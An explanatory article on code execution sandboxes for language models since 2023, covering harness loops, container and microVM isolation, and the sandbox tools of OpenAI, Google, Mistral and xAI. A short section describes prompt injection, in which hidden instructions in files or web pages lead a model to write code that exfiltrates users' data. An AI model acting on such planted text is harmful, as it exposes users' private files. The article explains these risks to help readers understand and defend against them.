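# Code execution sandboxes for language models since 2023: how OpenAI's Code Interpreter was copied and changed

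## How a language model runs code

A code execution sandbox is an isolated environment for running code that a language model has written, so that errors or malicious code cannot reach other systems. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, and they can write programs because their training text includes a great deal of source code. However, predicting text is an unreliable way to add up a long column of figures, and it cannot open a spreadsheet. In March 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a Python interpreter (a program that runs Python code) inside a closed environment on its own servers, and called the feature Code Interpreter. Most large model vendors have since built something similar. Running the code on the vendor's servers is called hosted execution, and the alternative is to run it on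 the user's or developer's own machine.

### The loop

A model cannot run anything. Its output is text, and some of that text happens to be code. When people speak of a model using a tool, as the OpenAI engineers Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026), in *From model to agent*, explain, "the model actually only proposes a tool call". A separate, ordinary program reads the proposal and acts on it. Developers often call this program the harness, and the sequence goes like this:

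1. The harness sends the model a block of text: the user's request, the conversation so far, and a description of the available tools, one of which runs code.
2. The model writes either a final answer or a tool call, which is a passage in an agreed format that contains the code.
3. The harness recognises the call, takes out the code and passes it to the sandbox, which runs it.
4. The sandbox returns whatever the program printed, any error message, and a return code (zero for success, another number for failure). The harness adds all this to the conversation as text.
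5. The model receives the longer conversation and writes again. If the program worked, the new text is usually the answer. If it crashed, the new text may be a corrected program, and the process goes back to step 3.

The loop stops when the model writes a reply with no tool call in it.

*Sandbox Agents*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes the boundary between the harness and the compute (the machine where the commands run) as the "key split". The model can propose code, but whoever operates the harness and the sandbox decides where it runs and what it can access. The model sees only the text that comes back. For example, according to the documentation for Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the equivalent feature for Claude, the service collects any files that a command leaves in a particular folder and makes them available to the developer, but Claude never receives the list. Anthropic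 therefore suggests prompting Claude to print the folder's contents in the same command, so that the text output confirms that the files exist.

### Ten numbers

The same documentation opens with a request for the mean and standard deviation of the whole numbers from 1 to 10. The sum is small enough to check by hand. Given that request, a model might write a tool call containing this program:

```python
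import statistics

numbers = [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10]
print(statistics.mean(numbers))
print(round(statistics.pstdev(numbers), 4))
print(round(statistics.stdev(numbers), 4))
```

The sandbox runs it and returns three lines:

```
5.5
2.8723
3.0277
```

Once those lines are in the conversation, the model can answer that the mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 2.87 if the ten numbers are the whole population, or 3.03 if they are a sample.

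The squared distances from the mean, 5.5, add up to 82.5. The population formula divides that by 10 and takes the square root of 8.25. The sample formula divides by 9 and takes the square root of about 9.17. The request doesn't specify which formula the user wants. Running code makes the arithmetic dependable, but the model still chooses the formula, so a program that printed only one result could run without any error and still answer the wrong question.

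The sum in the example doesn't need a sandbox. Anthropic says Claude answers simple arithmetic directly and runs code when a problem involves large numbers, many steps or a need for precision, or when the user asks for code, as in the example. The number of steps matters because errors compound. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) calculates in a footnote that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has about a 0.5% chance (0.9 to the power of 50) of getting 50 additions right in a row. At 99% accuracy per addition, the chance is still only about 61%. These figures are illustrative and assume that errors are independent. An interpreter follows fixed rules, so its fiftieth addition is as reliable as its first, and a couple of lines of code can do all fifty.

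### The parts of a sandbox

The code that arrives at step 3 may be buggy or hostile, so sandbox developers usually isolate it in a container or a microVM.

A container is an isolated set of processes and files that shares the host machine's operating system kernel, the core program that manages memory, files and network connections for everything else on the machine. MIT's lecture notes *Containers and virtual machines* (2025) describe how the Linux kernel isolates a container. It uses namespaces to restrict the files, processes and network addresses that a program can name, and control groups to cap the program's use of memory and processor time. The shared kernel is the weak point. Linux offers programs about 350 system calls (requests to the kernel), and a standard Docker container blocks only 44 of them. A very large body of code handles these calls, and every year people find new bugs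 in it that would let a program escape the container.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Code inside it makes system calls to that kernel, and to reach the host it would also have to break through the monitor, the program that simulates the hardware. Firecracker, the microVM software that Amazon uses for its Lambda service, needs 36 of the host's system calls. It has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with 1.4 million for QEMU, an older and more general monitor. According to MIT's notes, escapes from virtual machines are discovered less than once a year. Virtual machines have traditionally started slowly and each needed a fixed block of memory, but Firecracker's developers reduced both problems by leaving out most of the simulated devices. In *SideKernel*, a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, Prasakis (2026) also ranks containers below microVMs, but adds that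 security depends on the quality of the implementation as well as the design.

Another way to isolate code is gVisor, which intercepts a container's system calls and handles them in an ordinary program outside the kernel. This is safer than a plain container but slower, because every call goes through that extra program. A guide by Luis Cardoso, which the developer Willison (2026) summarised on his blog, also lists WebAssembly and similar systems, which confine code within a language runtime.

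A sandbox needs storage for files, such as a spreadsheet that the user uploads or a chart that the program draws. It also needs limits on time and memory, because a model can easily write a loop that never ends. Anthropic's container, for instance, has 5 GiB of memory, 5 GiB of disk and one processor, and the service returns an error for any call that exceeds a maximum time. The sandbox also needs rules for which machines the code may contact and how long the environment and its contents last. Code in Anthropic's containers may not contact any other machines, and the containers expire 30 days after creation.

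### Packages, network and persistence

Most of these parts look alike from one vendor to the next. The differences that users notice come largely from three choices.

Vendors decide which packages the code can use. A package is a ready-made software library, usually fetched from a public registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). Python's built-in tools are enough for simple arithmetic, but reading a PDF or fitting a statistical model generally takes packages. If a vendor only preinstalls a fixed set, the model has to work with those packages or write the missing functions itself. If the vendor lets the code install more, the sandbox normally needs some kind of outside connection. This can be a package proxy, a server that fetches packages from public registries for the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't need general internet access.

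Vendors also have to decide which other machines, if any, code in the sandbox can connect to. They can block this outbound network access, allow it freely, or limit it to the internet domains on an allowlist. With access, a program can download today's exchange rates or query a company's database, but it can also send data out of the sandbox.

The remaining choice is session persistence, which means whether files, variables in memory, or both are kept between runs of code, and for how long. Suppose the user in the example then asks for the same figures without the 10. If variables are kept, the model can remove the 10 from the existing list, `numbers`. If only files are kept and the first program saved none, the model has to write out the list again. This is easy for ten numbers, but if an earlier program spent several minutes cleaning a table of a million rows, the model has to run the cleaning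 again.

### Prompt injection and data exfiltration

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page, and a model that reads them mistakes them for its user's wishes. In the opening example of OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a user asks for help with a task and the AI visits a website where an attacker has inserted a prompt. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions because it handles both as text to continue, so defenders may never be able to rule the attack out.

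Data exfiltration is the unauthorised sending of private data out of a system. It is one way prompt injection does serious harm in a code execution sandbox, since a model that mistakes a planted sentence for a request can write code to carry it out, and the harness will pass that code on like any other. Stronger isolation does little to prevent this. Prasakis separates two tasks that are often confused: protecting the host machine from the code, which isolation does, and keeping data from leaving the sandbox, which depends on controlling the network. A microVM with open internet access protects the vendor's servers but leaves the user's uploaded files exposed.

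### Before March 2023

OpenAI's researchers needed a sandbox well before ChatGPT existed. In July 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al.) introduced Codex, a model trained on public code from GitHub. The researchers scored Codex by running its programs against tests, generating 200 programs for each of 164 problems, or 32,800 in all. They ran this untrusted code under gVisor, behind firewall rules that blocked every connection except those the experiment needed, and listed data exfiltration among the dangers. They used the sandbox only to mark the programs right or wrong, and no output went back to the model. A few months later, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to returning results to the model in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Their model wrote its solution in words and marked each calculation with special brackets.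 Software then evaluated the marked expression in Python and replaced the model's digits with the result.

In November 2022 two groups had the model hand the whole calculation to an interpreter. In *PAL*, short for Program-Aided Language Models, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave Codex a few sample problems with solutions in Python. Codex then wrote a program for each new problem, and an ordinary interpreter ran it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, PAL solved 72.0%, compared with 65.6% for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out both the reasoning and the arithmetic in words. When the researchers replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, PAL solved 61.2% and chain of thought 23.1%. They compared 25 chain-of-thought answers across the easy and hard versions and found nearly identical reasoning in 16, which suggested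 that the main problem was arithmetic. They also had Codex write the Python and then predict its result without running it. The score on GSM8K fell to 23.2%, not far above the 19.7% that Codex managed with no working at all. This is the best evidence in the paper that the benefit came from running the code, since the model was still writing programs. The method did require a model that was good at writing code. With text-davinci-001, an older OpenAI model that was weak at it, chain of thought did better.

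Program of Thoughts, which Chen and colleagues published shortly afterwards, worked in much the same way and beat chain of thought by an average of about 12 percentage points across eight datasets. The gains were largest on questions about company finances, where the figures run into the millions. Vendors have long since replaced the models tested, and the advantage was already smaller with GPT-4, which the group added in a later version of the paper. On GSM8K, the gain from running code fell from 8.5 points with Codex to 5.2 with GPT-4, and on FinQA, a financial dataset, it fell from about 24 points to 16. Running the code also did not correct mistakes in the program itself. Of 198 failures on another financial dataset, 47% came from giving a variable the wrong value, 33% from faulty logic, and a further 15% from both. The researchers also faced an early version of the package problem. They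 worried about dangerous generated code, so they barred programs from importing anything beyond a few predefined modules, and acknowledged that this might hurt the method on other kinds of task.

*Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of ways to improve models' reasoning, still treats the two methods as representative of their kind. Neither method worked quite like the loop that later products use. On one dataset, Program of Thoughts returned the program's result to the model, which could then, for example, turn "2.05 hours after 11 a.m." into a clock time. Gao and colleagues noted that a program could be run piece by piece, with each result fed back to the model before it wrote the next piece, but for simplicity they ran each program once, after the model had finished writing it.

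## ChatGPT Code Interpreter, 2023 to 2024

Unlike the research systems of 2022, ChatGPT's Code Interpreter returned the result of every run to the model, which could then write more code. OpenAI announced it on 23 March 2023 as one of the first ChatGPT plugins, tools that let the chatbot look up current information, run computations or use other companies' services. Expedia, Wolfram and ten other companies built plugins for the launch. OpenAI itself hosted two, a web browser and Code Interpreter, and gradually admitted users from a waiting list.

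### The first design

OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), describes a Python interpreter in a "sandboxed, firewalled execution environment" with some temporary disk space. The tool ran only Python. Users could upload files and download the results. The code could not access the internet, and OpenAI capped each session's resources. A session lasted as long as the chat, up to an unspecified time limit, and each run of code could build on the previous ones.

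OpenAI's main concern was that code written by a model might have unintended effects outside the sandbox. It acknowledged that blocking internet access made Code Interpreter less useful, but called this "the right initial tradeoff". Code Interpreter could run any Python program on a user's files, and other plugins were supposed to handle contact with the outside world. The browser plugin, for example, ran as a separate service that could retrieve web pages but not submit forms or run programs. OpenAI had some reason for caution, because its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injections, send fraudulent emails and misuse the information they received.

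In July 2023, users listed more than 330 preinstalled packages in Code Interpreter, according to Latent Space's *Code Interpreter == GPT 4.5* (2023), an essay published with a recorded discussion among developers. They included pandas for tables of data, Matplotlib for charts, Tesseract for reading text in images, and the machine learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow. Uploads were limited to 100 MB, but the sandbox could unpack compressed files, so users could compress a somewhat larger spreadsheet to fit.

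An early test by Simon Willison in April 2023 shows what a session was like. He wanted to compare the speed of two ways to detect that a database's structure had changed. ChatGPT wrote a timing program, which crashed because it tried to create a table that already existed. Without another prompt, ChatGPT explained the error, rewrote the program and ran it successfully. When Willison asked for a chart, the next program used the variables the earlier one had left in memory. The whole exercise took less than five minutes.

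Willison's transcript also contains a mistake that would not trigger an error message. The program started its clock before it created the tables, so its timings included work that he did not want to measure. ChatGPT calculated from those timings that one method was 1.36 times faster than the other with 100 tables, and 2.33 times faster with 200. Willison later told ChatGPT to start the clock after creating the tables. When the new program ran, the sandbox returned only "Code execution state reset", and the variables were gone. ChatGPT had to load the libraries and define its functions again. The reset caused little trouble because the program generated its own test data.

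### Missing packages

Programs in the sandbox could not download packages that weren't preinstalled. At the end of April 2023, Willison reported in *Expanding ChatGPT Code Interpreter with Python packages, Deno and Lua* that users could upload a package's files and have ChatGPT install them. They also had to upload the package's dependencies, and repeat the process in each new chat. He also got the sandbox to run JavaScript and Lua, which OpenAI had not offered.

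It is unclear how long this remained possible. In the July discussion that Latent Space recorded, Willison said that uploaded packages and programs no longer seemed to work. He later added a note to his April post that uploaded programs still ran, although ChatGPT often replied that they could not. By July 2024 he was installing uploaded packages again, as he described in a post about the database DuckDB (one of his *32 posts tagged "code-interpreter"*). OpenAI may have tightened the sandbox and later relaxed it, or the model may have refused more often at some times than at others. Users could not easily tell which had happened, because the model's descriptions of its own sandbox were unreliable.

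In the July discussion, Willison reasonably asked what harm he could do inside a container with no network and with limits on its processor, disk and running time. Uploading a package did not open a network connection, and a model that can write any Python program can already write much of what a package contains. The design's security depended mainly on isolation and the network block. The list of packages was more for convenience, although a restriction on running other programs would have given hostile code fewer ways to attack the container.

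In July 2024 the developer Nico Ritschel found a way to avoid the manual uploads. OpenAI had begun letting users build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and Ritschel's GPT fetched packages from PyPI through a permitted feature for bringing in files from other services. Willison wrote in *pip install GPT* that he hadn't thought this was possible. The effort people put into these methods is evidence of demand, at least among experienced developers. We don't know how many ordinary users needed a missing package. Some companies saw a market early. In August 2023, *ChatGPT Plugin by E2B* (Tizkova, 2023) advertised a rival plugin with internet access and a choice of languages.

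### Release and reception

OpenAI began releasing Code Interpreter to all subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan, on 6 July 2023, and expected to finish within a week. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, it was a beta feature on the web that users had to switch on in their settings. On 3 August OpenAI announced that users would be able to upload several files at once. Latent Space put the number of Plus subscribers at about two million and reported that more than 17,000 people had listened to its discussion of the release.

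Much of the enthusiasm was about people who could not program being able to analyze data. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, used the early version for a couple of months before writing a guide on his blog One Useful Thing, *What AI can do with a toolbox... Getting started with Code Interpreter*. He uploaded a public list of superheroes and their powers with a one-line request to see what was in it, and ChatGPT corrected some wrong column names. When he asked how to predict a hero's powers, it built a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees. Mollick wrote that the tool had finished in seconds things that took him weeks to master during his doctorate. His impression, not based on a count, was that it made fewer errors than he would expect from a human analyst. He disagreed with ChatGPT's decision to fill in missing numbers with averages,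 because he would have left those entries out, and he recommended that users check both the results and the method.

The press took up Mollick's account. Fortune's *Wharton professor says 'things that took me weeks to master...'* (Pastis, 2023) presented the tool as a personal data analyst that anyone with $20 could have. Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, described it in much the same way. Willison, who had less of a stake in the product, called it the most exciting tool in AI. He particularly liked that ChatGPT could test the code it wrote. Ordinary ChatGPT often invented functions, and he said Code Interpreter made the same mistakes but found and fixed them before giving its final answer.

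The complaints in the same discussion were mostly about sessions. When a session timed out, the user lost the uploaded files and the variables, and links to finished files stopped working. The conversation stayed on the screen and in the model's input, so the model kept writing code for files that were no longer there. One participant described it getting stuck in a loop of failed attempts, and another advised people to stop and open a new chat. Willison pointed out that the transcript at least made it fairly easy to repeat the work.

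Some people also ran into the network block. One participant wanted to add facts to a table of superheroes. The model could have supplied them from its training, but Code Interpreter kept trying to add them with a program, which could not call a language model over the internet. He found ordinary GPT-4 better for this task. Reactions to the time limit were more mixed. When one program took too long on a large table, ChatGPT wrote a shorter one that used a sample of the data. The participant who described this was pleased, but said that at other times he would want the full calculation to finish.

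The service was also down overnight for about nine hours on 14 and 15 July 2023, according to *Code Interpreter is currently under maintenance* (2023), a notice on OpenAI's status page.

Willison said in July 2023 that Code Interpreter had no documentation, and that he and others had worked out the list of packages by having ChatGPT inspect its own sandbox. The lack of documentation mattered because ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about what it could do. In March 2024, Willison (2024) wrote in *Building and testing C extensions for SQLite with ChatGPT Code Interpreter* that it was "infuriating" when ChatGPT denied abilities he knew it had. The sandbox contained a C compiler, for example, but he had to coax ChatGPT into using it. He got a working prototype in C, a language he didn't know well, in about an hour and mostly from his phone. Along the way, ChatGPT kept making variants of the same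 mistake until he gave up and started a new session. He would not have used the result in earnest without testing it thoroughly and checking it for security problems.

### The MATH study

Most of these accounts come from enthusiasts who were trying things out. In August 2023, Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested the tool more systematically in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter...*. They used MATH, a set of competition-style problems in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty.

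The researchers first varied how much code the model could use, with one prompt that forbade code, one that allowed a single block, and one that set no restriction. Allowing a single block raised the score by 6.9 percentage points over no code. With no restriction, the model usually ran code several times and did better still, answering 69.69% of the problems correctly. They suggested that it improved further because it could work in short pieces, with reasoning in between, and could correct itself when a program crashed or returned an implausible number. The experiment could not separate these two effects because the single-block prompt ruled out both.

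They then asked the model to check its answers. In the main version, it had to write more code to verify its solution. If the check failed, it was supposed to revise the solution and check again. If it could find no good way to check, it marked the answer as uncertain. For comparison, they also had the model check its answers in words alone.

| Condition | Correct on MATH |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 without Code Interpreter | 42.20% |
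| Code Interpreter, no restriction | 69.69% |
| The same, with a check in words | 69.29% |
| The same, with a check in code | 73.54% |
| Check in code, plus a weighted vote over 16 solutions | 84.32% |

Checking answers in code raised the score in all seven subjects, while checking them in words did not improve the overall score and lowered it in four subjects. With code checks, the score rose from 77.2% to 85.6% in number theory but only from 53.4% to 54.0% in geometry. Code probably works better because a program can test a candidate number directly, by substituting it into an equation or trying every case, while a second look in words tends to repeat the reasoning that produced the error. Geometry problems often depend on a diagram, which the researchers offered as a reason for the small gain there.

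When the model's code check returned true, the answer was correct about 96% of the time. But the same model wrote both the solution and the check, so a misreading of the question could affect both. Easier problems were probably also easier to verify, which would raise the figure.

The last row of the table adds a vote. The model solved each problem 16 times, and each solution counted towards its answer with a weight that depended on the check:

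score(*a*) = *w*<sub>T</sub> × *n*<sub>T</sub>(*a*) + *w*<sub>U</sub> × *n*<sub>U</sub>(*a*) + *w*<sub>F</sub> × *n*<sub>F</sub>(*a*)

Here *n*<sub>T</sub>(*a*), *n*<sub>U</sub>(*a*) and *n*<sub>F</sub>(*a*) are the numbers of solutions with the answer *a* whose checks came out as true, uncertain and false, respectively, and the *w*s are the weights. Suppose the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. If three solutions give 12 and fail their checks, while two give 15 and pass, 12 scores 0.6 and 15 scores 2. The method therefore chooses 15, although a majority vote would have chosen 12. Zhou and colleagues found that this method beat a majority vote as long as verified answers had the most weight.

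The paper's full method scored 84.3%, a gain of 14.63 points over Code Interpreter's own 69.69%. The check contributed 3.85 of those points, and the other 10.78 came only when the model solved every problem 16 times. The larger rise in the paper's abstract, from 53.9% to 84.3%, is a less fair comparison because 53.9% was the score of an earlier prompting method for GPT-4 without Code Interpreter.

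Some of the 27.5-point gap between GPT-4 and Code Interpreter may be due to the model rather than the sandbox. Latent Space argued that OpenAI had released both a sandbox and a model that was better at writing code, and OpenAI described Code Interpreter in its March notes as "an experimental ChatGPT model". Comparisons within Code Interpreter avoid this problem, and in those a single block of code had a much smaller effect, 6.9 points. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, Code Interpreter scored 92.9% and GPT-4 without it scored 92.0%. By then GPT-4 made few arithmetic mistakes on problems that simple, so an interpreter had little to correct.

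The preinstalled packages also seem to have mattered. In the study, the model's programs used SymPy, a package for symbolic algebra, more than twice as often as Python's built-in mathematics module.

Newer models solve nearly all of MATH, and OpenAI replaced this version of GPT-4 long ago, so the scores are of little use for judging current systems. The finding that a check helps more when the model runs code may well still hold, but this study tested only one model.

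### A new name and an API

On 28 August 2023 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for businesses and renamed the tool. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023) promised customers unlimited access to "advanced data analysis (formerly known as Code Interpreter)". Mollick had complained in July that the old name was terrible because the people who stood to gain most did not code. The new name was too narrow, since the tool could also edit images, convert files and test software. Pluralsight's *ChatGPT's Code Interpreter is now Advanced Data Analysis* criticised both names and suggested that OpenAI may have chosen the second to attract business customers. The change also confused people. In *Is Code Interpreter off...?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who could no longer find the tool asked whether OpenAI had switched it off.

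Developers who wanted the same tool in their own products had to wait until 6 November 2023, when OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) introduced a test version of the Assistants API, a service for building assistants on top of OpenAI's models. One of its tools ran Python in a sandbox on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI called this tool Code Interpreter, a name that ChatGPT had already dropped. Developers could read the model's code and the output of each run, and could upload files of up to 512 MB, about five times the limit that ChatGPT users had reported in July.

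OpenAI charged $0.03 per session for Code Interpreter in the Assistants API, after a free period that ended on 13 December 2023. In *Assistants Code Intepreter API*, a thread on the same forum, Landon asked whether a chat that ran code ten times would cost $0.30 or $0.03. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Assistants Code Interpreter*, each conversation had its own session, which stayed active for one hour by default. Ten runs in one conversation within an hour would therefore cost $0.03, and an application with a thousand users running code in separate conversations during the same hour would pay $30. OpenAI later moved the same features to the newer Responses API and scheduled the Assistants API to shut down on 26 August 2026.

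In ChatGPT, the most visible changes of 2024 were to the interface. From 16 May, OpenAI let paying users import files from Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive, work with tables and charts in a larger view, and download charts ready for a presentation. The documentation did not improve much. In November 2024 Willison found that the rules of OpenAI's bug bounty, a programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, described the sandbox better than the help pages did. In March 2025 he wrote that the tool was still his favourite of its kind, despite very few upgrades in the two years since its release. He credited another user, Riley Goodside, with spotting that OpenAI had made it available with other models, including the reasoning model o3-mini, a change the release notes did not yet mention. He did not report until early 2026 that ChatGPT could install packages from public registries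 and run Bash commands, and he couldn't find any documentation for that either.

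## Code execution at Google, Mistral and xAI

Google added code execution to its chatbot, Bard, on 7 June 2023, about eleven weeks after OpenAI announced Code Interpreter and a month before OpenAI released it to all Plus subscribers. Bard ran code automatically, whereas ChatGPT users had to select Code Interpreter, so Bard's users might not notice that any code had run.

### Bard's background code

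*Bard is getting better at logic and reasoning* (Krawczyk and Subramanya, 2023) describes "implicit code execution", in which Bard identified prompts that might benefit from code, wrote and ran a program in the background, and used the result in its answer. The programs were in Python, according to The Decoder's *Bard can now spell Lollipop backwards*. Krawczyk and Subramanya's examples were finding the prime factors of 15,683,615, calculating the growth of savings, and reversing the word "Lollipop". Language models can easily misspell a reversed word because they handle text in fragments that often contain several letters, but a one-line program gets it right.

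Google reported that the method improved accuracy by about 30% on word and maths problems in its internal tests. Krawczyk and Subramanya did not give the starting score or say whether the gain was relative or in percentage points, so a score of 50% could have risen to 65% or to 80%. They also warned that Bard might not write code when it should, might write the wrong code, or might leave the code out of its answer. Without the code, a user could not tell whether a program had calculated a wrong total or the model had predicted it.

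### The Gemini API tool

In 2024 Google added a code execution tool to the Gemini API, which lets developers use Gemini models in their own software. The developer enables the tool, and the model decides when to use it. As of March 2025, the model could run code for up to 30 seconds at a time, and up to five times without a new prompt, according to *Gemini 2.0 Deep Dive* (Stephen and Martins, 2025).

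Most of the limits still hold in late 2026. According to Google's current documentation, *Code execution*, the tool runs only Python, although the model can write code in other languages. Each run is limited to 30 seconds. The sandbox comes with 37 listed libraries, and developers cannot install their own.

Google's current documentation describes the limit of five as a limit on retries. If a program produces an error, the model may rewrite it up to five times. Unlike the 2025 description, this does not rule out a task that takes seven short programs, all of which work. Google does not explain whether it changed the limit or only the description.

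Stephen and Martins wrote that Google wanted to expand the set of libraries soon. Google's current documentation lists 37 libraries, the same ones as an older version from when most of its examples used Gemini 2.5. They include libraries for tables, charts, statistics, symbolic algebra, maps and chess. Code Interpreter's list had more than 330 packages, but it may have included many supporting packages that Google leaves off its own.

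Starting with Gemini 2.0, developers could send a table or a text file to the sandbox, and the model could return a chart drawn with Matplotlib. In one of Google's demonstrations, the model looked for the shortest round trip through five Spanish cities. Its first program failed because of a library error, so it corrected the program, calculated the distances and drew the route on a graph.

Google restricts files much more than OpenAI does in ChatGPT. An input file must fit in the model's context window, the amount of text that the model can process at once. For Gemini 2.0 Flash in AI Studio, Google's site for trying its models, the limit was one million tokens, or roughly 2 MB of text, compared with ChatGPT's 100 MB in 2023. The sandbox includes libraries that write Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, but the only output files that Google describes are images.

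Google charges for tokens but adds no fee for code execution. It bills the program and its printed output twice, first as input, because the model reads them before writing its answer, and again as output when Google returns them to the developer. A program that prints an entire table therefore costs more than one that prints only the total. Google also warns that enabling code execution can make the model worse at other tasks, such as writing a story.

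The documentation does not mention whether programs can contact other machines. Google Cloud's *Code execution*, which covers the same tool on Google's platform for businesses, describes a "fixed, isolated environment" but doesn't specify the network rules either. Developers can combine the tool with Google Search, so the model can look up a figure and use it in a program without the program needing a connection. OpenAI divided the work similarly between its browser plugin and Code Interpreter in 2023.

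Google's documentation also doesn't specify whether this tool keeps variables and files when a developer continues a conversation over several requests. It gives no reason for the fixed library list or the time limit.

### Code for examining images

With Gemini 3 Flash, Google extended the tool to images. If a user sends a photograph of a factory floor and asks for the reading on a distant gauge, the model can write a program that crops and enlarges the area around the gauge, then examine the new image to answer the question. Cropping presumably helps because the model can devote more of its processing to that area, even though the crop contains no detail that was missing from the original photograph.

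Google lists two other uses. The model can read the prices on a receipt and add them up in code, or it can draw on the image, for example with arrows that show how objects are related. If the model misreads an 8 on the receipt as a 3, though, the total will be wrong even if the code adds correctly.

Developers have to enable both code execution and the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons before it answers. Google's examples include counting the pedals in a photograph of musical equipment and reading the numbers on an electronic chip. The documentation does not report how much cropping the images improves accuracy. Google's older documentation calls the feature Visual Thinking, Google Cloud calls it Agentic Vision, and the current Gemini API documentation calls it code execution with images.

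### Google's agent sandboxes

The Google Cloud version of the tool has the same 30-second limit and ban on installing libraries. Google's rules are very different for agents, which are models that work through longer tasks by using tools repeatedly. On 19 May 2026, *Introducing Managed Agents in the Gemini API* (Çevik and Schmid, 2026) announced a service that gives an agent its own Linux sandbox.

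According to Google's May documentation, *Environments in Managed Agents*, each sandbox had four processor cores and 16 GB of memory. The agent could install packages from PyPI and npm. Google saved and stopped the sandbox after 15 minutes without activity, and developers could resume it within seven days with its files and packages intact. During the preview, Google charged for the model's tokens but not for computing.

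By default, code in these Gemini API sandboxes can connect to any machine on the internet, though developers can set an allowlist or turn the network off. The autumn version of Google's documentation, *Environments in managed agents*, gave the same default. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes the opposite default for a very similar sandbox, with the same agent software and nearly the same preinstalled tools. Its network is off until the developer sets an allowlist, and the agent can't install packages until then. Google Cloud says this is to maintain "standard enterprise security boundaries".

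The allowlist can also be misleading. Several of Google's examples name particular domains, such as github.com, and then add an asterisk, which permits every other domain too, so the named entries only determine where Google attaches a password or access token.

As a useful precaution, Google adds these credentials to outgoing requests through a proxy outside the sandbox, so they never enter it. Hostile code could still use a credential to send requests to the permitted site while the agent is running, but it could not copy the credential and use it elsewhere later.

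### Mistral

The French company Mistral launched its Agents API on 27 May 2025, with a Python-based interpreter among its tools, as SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI gives developers a complete toolkit for building AI agents* (2025) reported. Willison wrote at the time that the announcement captured the features all the model vendors were converging on, and he listed code execution first.

Mistral took both the idea and the name of its tool from OpenAI. Mistral's documentation page, *Code Interpreter*, says the tool runs code in an isolated container and suggests using it for graphs, data analysis, mathematics and checking code. In the page's example, a developer asks for the first 20 Fibonacci numbers and receives the model's opening message, a record of the run with the code, its output and the start and finish times, and the final answer. The developer can therefore check the program, which Bard's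 users could not always do.

Mistral documents very little else about the sandbox. Its example is in Python, but it does not say whether other languages work. It also does not list the installed packages, the network rules, how long files or variables last, or the price. At launch the price was $30 per 1,000 calls, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral launches API for building AI agents that run Python*. A developer who needs a particular package would have to run code to find out whether it is installed, much as Willison and others did with ChatGPT in 2023.

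Mistral discloses much more about the sandbox for Vibe Code Web, its online coding agent. According to Mistral's *Sandbox environment*, the sandbox has outbound network access so the agent can install packages, fetch documentation and use other companies' services. Mistral manages this access, and users cannot yet set their own allowlists. The sandbox lasts for one session, and anything the agent has not saved to the code-hosting site GitHub is lost when the session ends.

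Unlike Google's proxy, Mistral's design gives the sandbox an access token for the GitHub repositories the user selects. Mistral advises users to keep important passwords out of the sandbox and to give it only the permissions it needs. This is sensible advice, since the sandbox has internet access and runs code written by a model, but it leaves users largely responsible for protecting their secrets.

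A third Mistral product, still in public preview, runs agents for hours or days. These agents have no sandbox unless the developer adds one, which can run on Mistral's servers or elsewhere. According to Mistral's *Managed Agents*, a deployed agent's session ends by default after 24 hours, or after four hours idle, and developers can raise both limits.

### xAI

xAI, which makes the Grok models, released its code execution tool on 15 October 2025, according to xAI's *Release Notes*. The company has since renamed itself twice, to SpaceXAI and then SpaceXSI, as Real Python's *Grok* notes, but its documentation still uses the old name in places. In November 2025, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Fast and Agent Tools API* (2025) promoted the tool as a way for developers to run Python without managing a sandbox themselves.

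xAI states the rules on network access and persistence for its basic tool more clearly than Google and Mistral do for theirs. xAI's *Code Execution Tool* describes a Python environment with common packages such as NumPy and pandas preinstalled. Code cannot contact external networks, and nothing persists between requests. xAI limits access to files "for security reasons", but does not explain the other restrictions. xAI also warns that time and memory are limited, but gives no figures and does not say whether code can install more packages.

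In one of xAI's examples, a developer asks Grok to analyze four quarters of sales (120,000, 135,000, 98,000 and 156,000) and then, in a second request, to predict the next quarter with a linear regression. Because state does not persist between requests, the second program cannot use any variables from the first. Grok has to copy the four figures from the conversation into a new program, which fits a straight line to them and predicts 145,000. With a large table, Grok could make mistakes copying the data.

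xAI's code execution tool costs $5 per 1,000 calls, plus tokens, according to the company's *Pricing* page, last updated in October 2026. That is a sixth of Mistral's launch price. xAI has charged this rate since November 2025, when it cut its tool prices by up to half.

### What changed from OpenAI's design

All three companies kept the basic arrangement of 2023, in which the vendor hosts an isolated Python environment and the model reads the results. xAI also kept the block on network access. It accepts OpenAI's name for the tool, `code_interpreter`, in requests that follow OpenAI's format, which makes it easier for developers to switch.

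The biggest documented change is in how long variables and files last. ChatGPT kept them until the session timed out, while xAI discards them after every request. xAI's approach avoids ChatGPT's problem with vanished files but probably suits short calculations better than a long analysis of one dataset.

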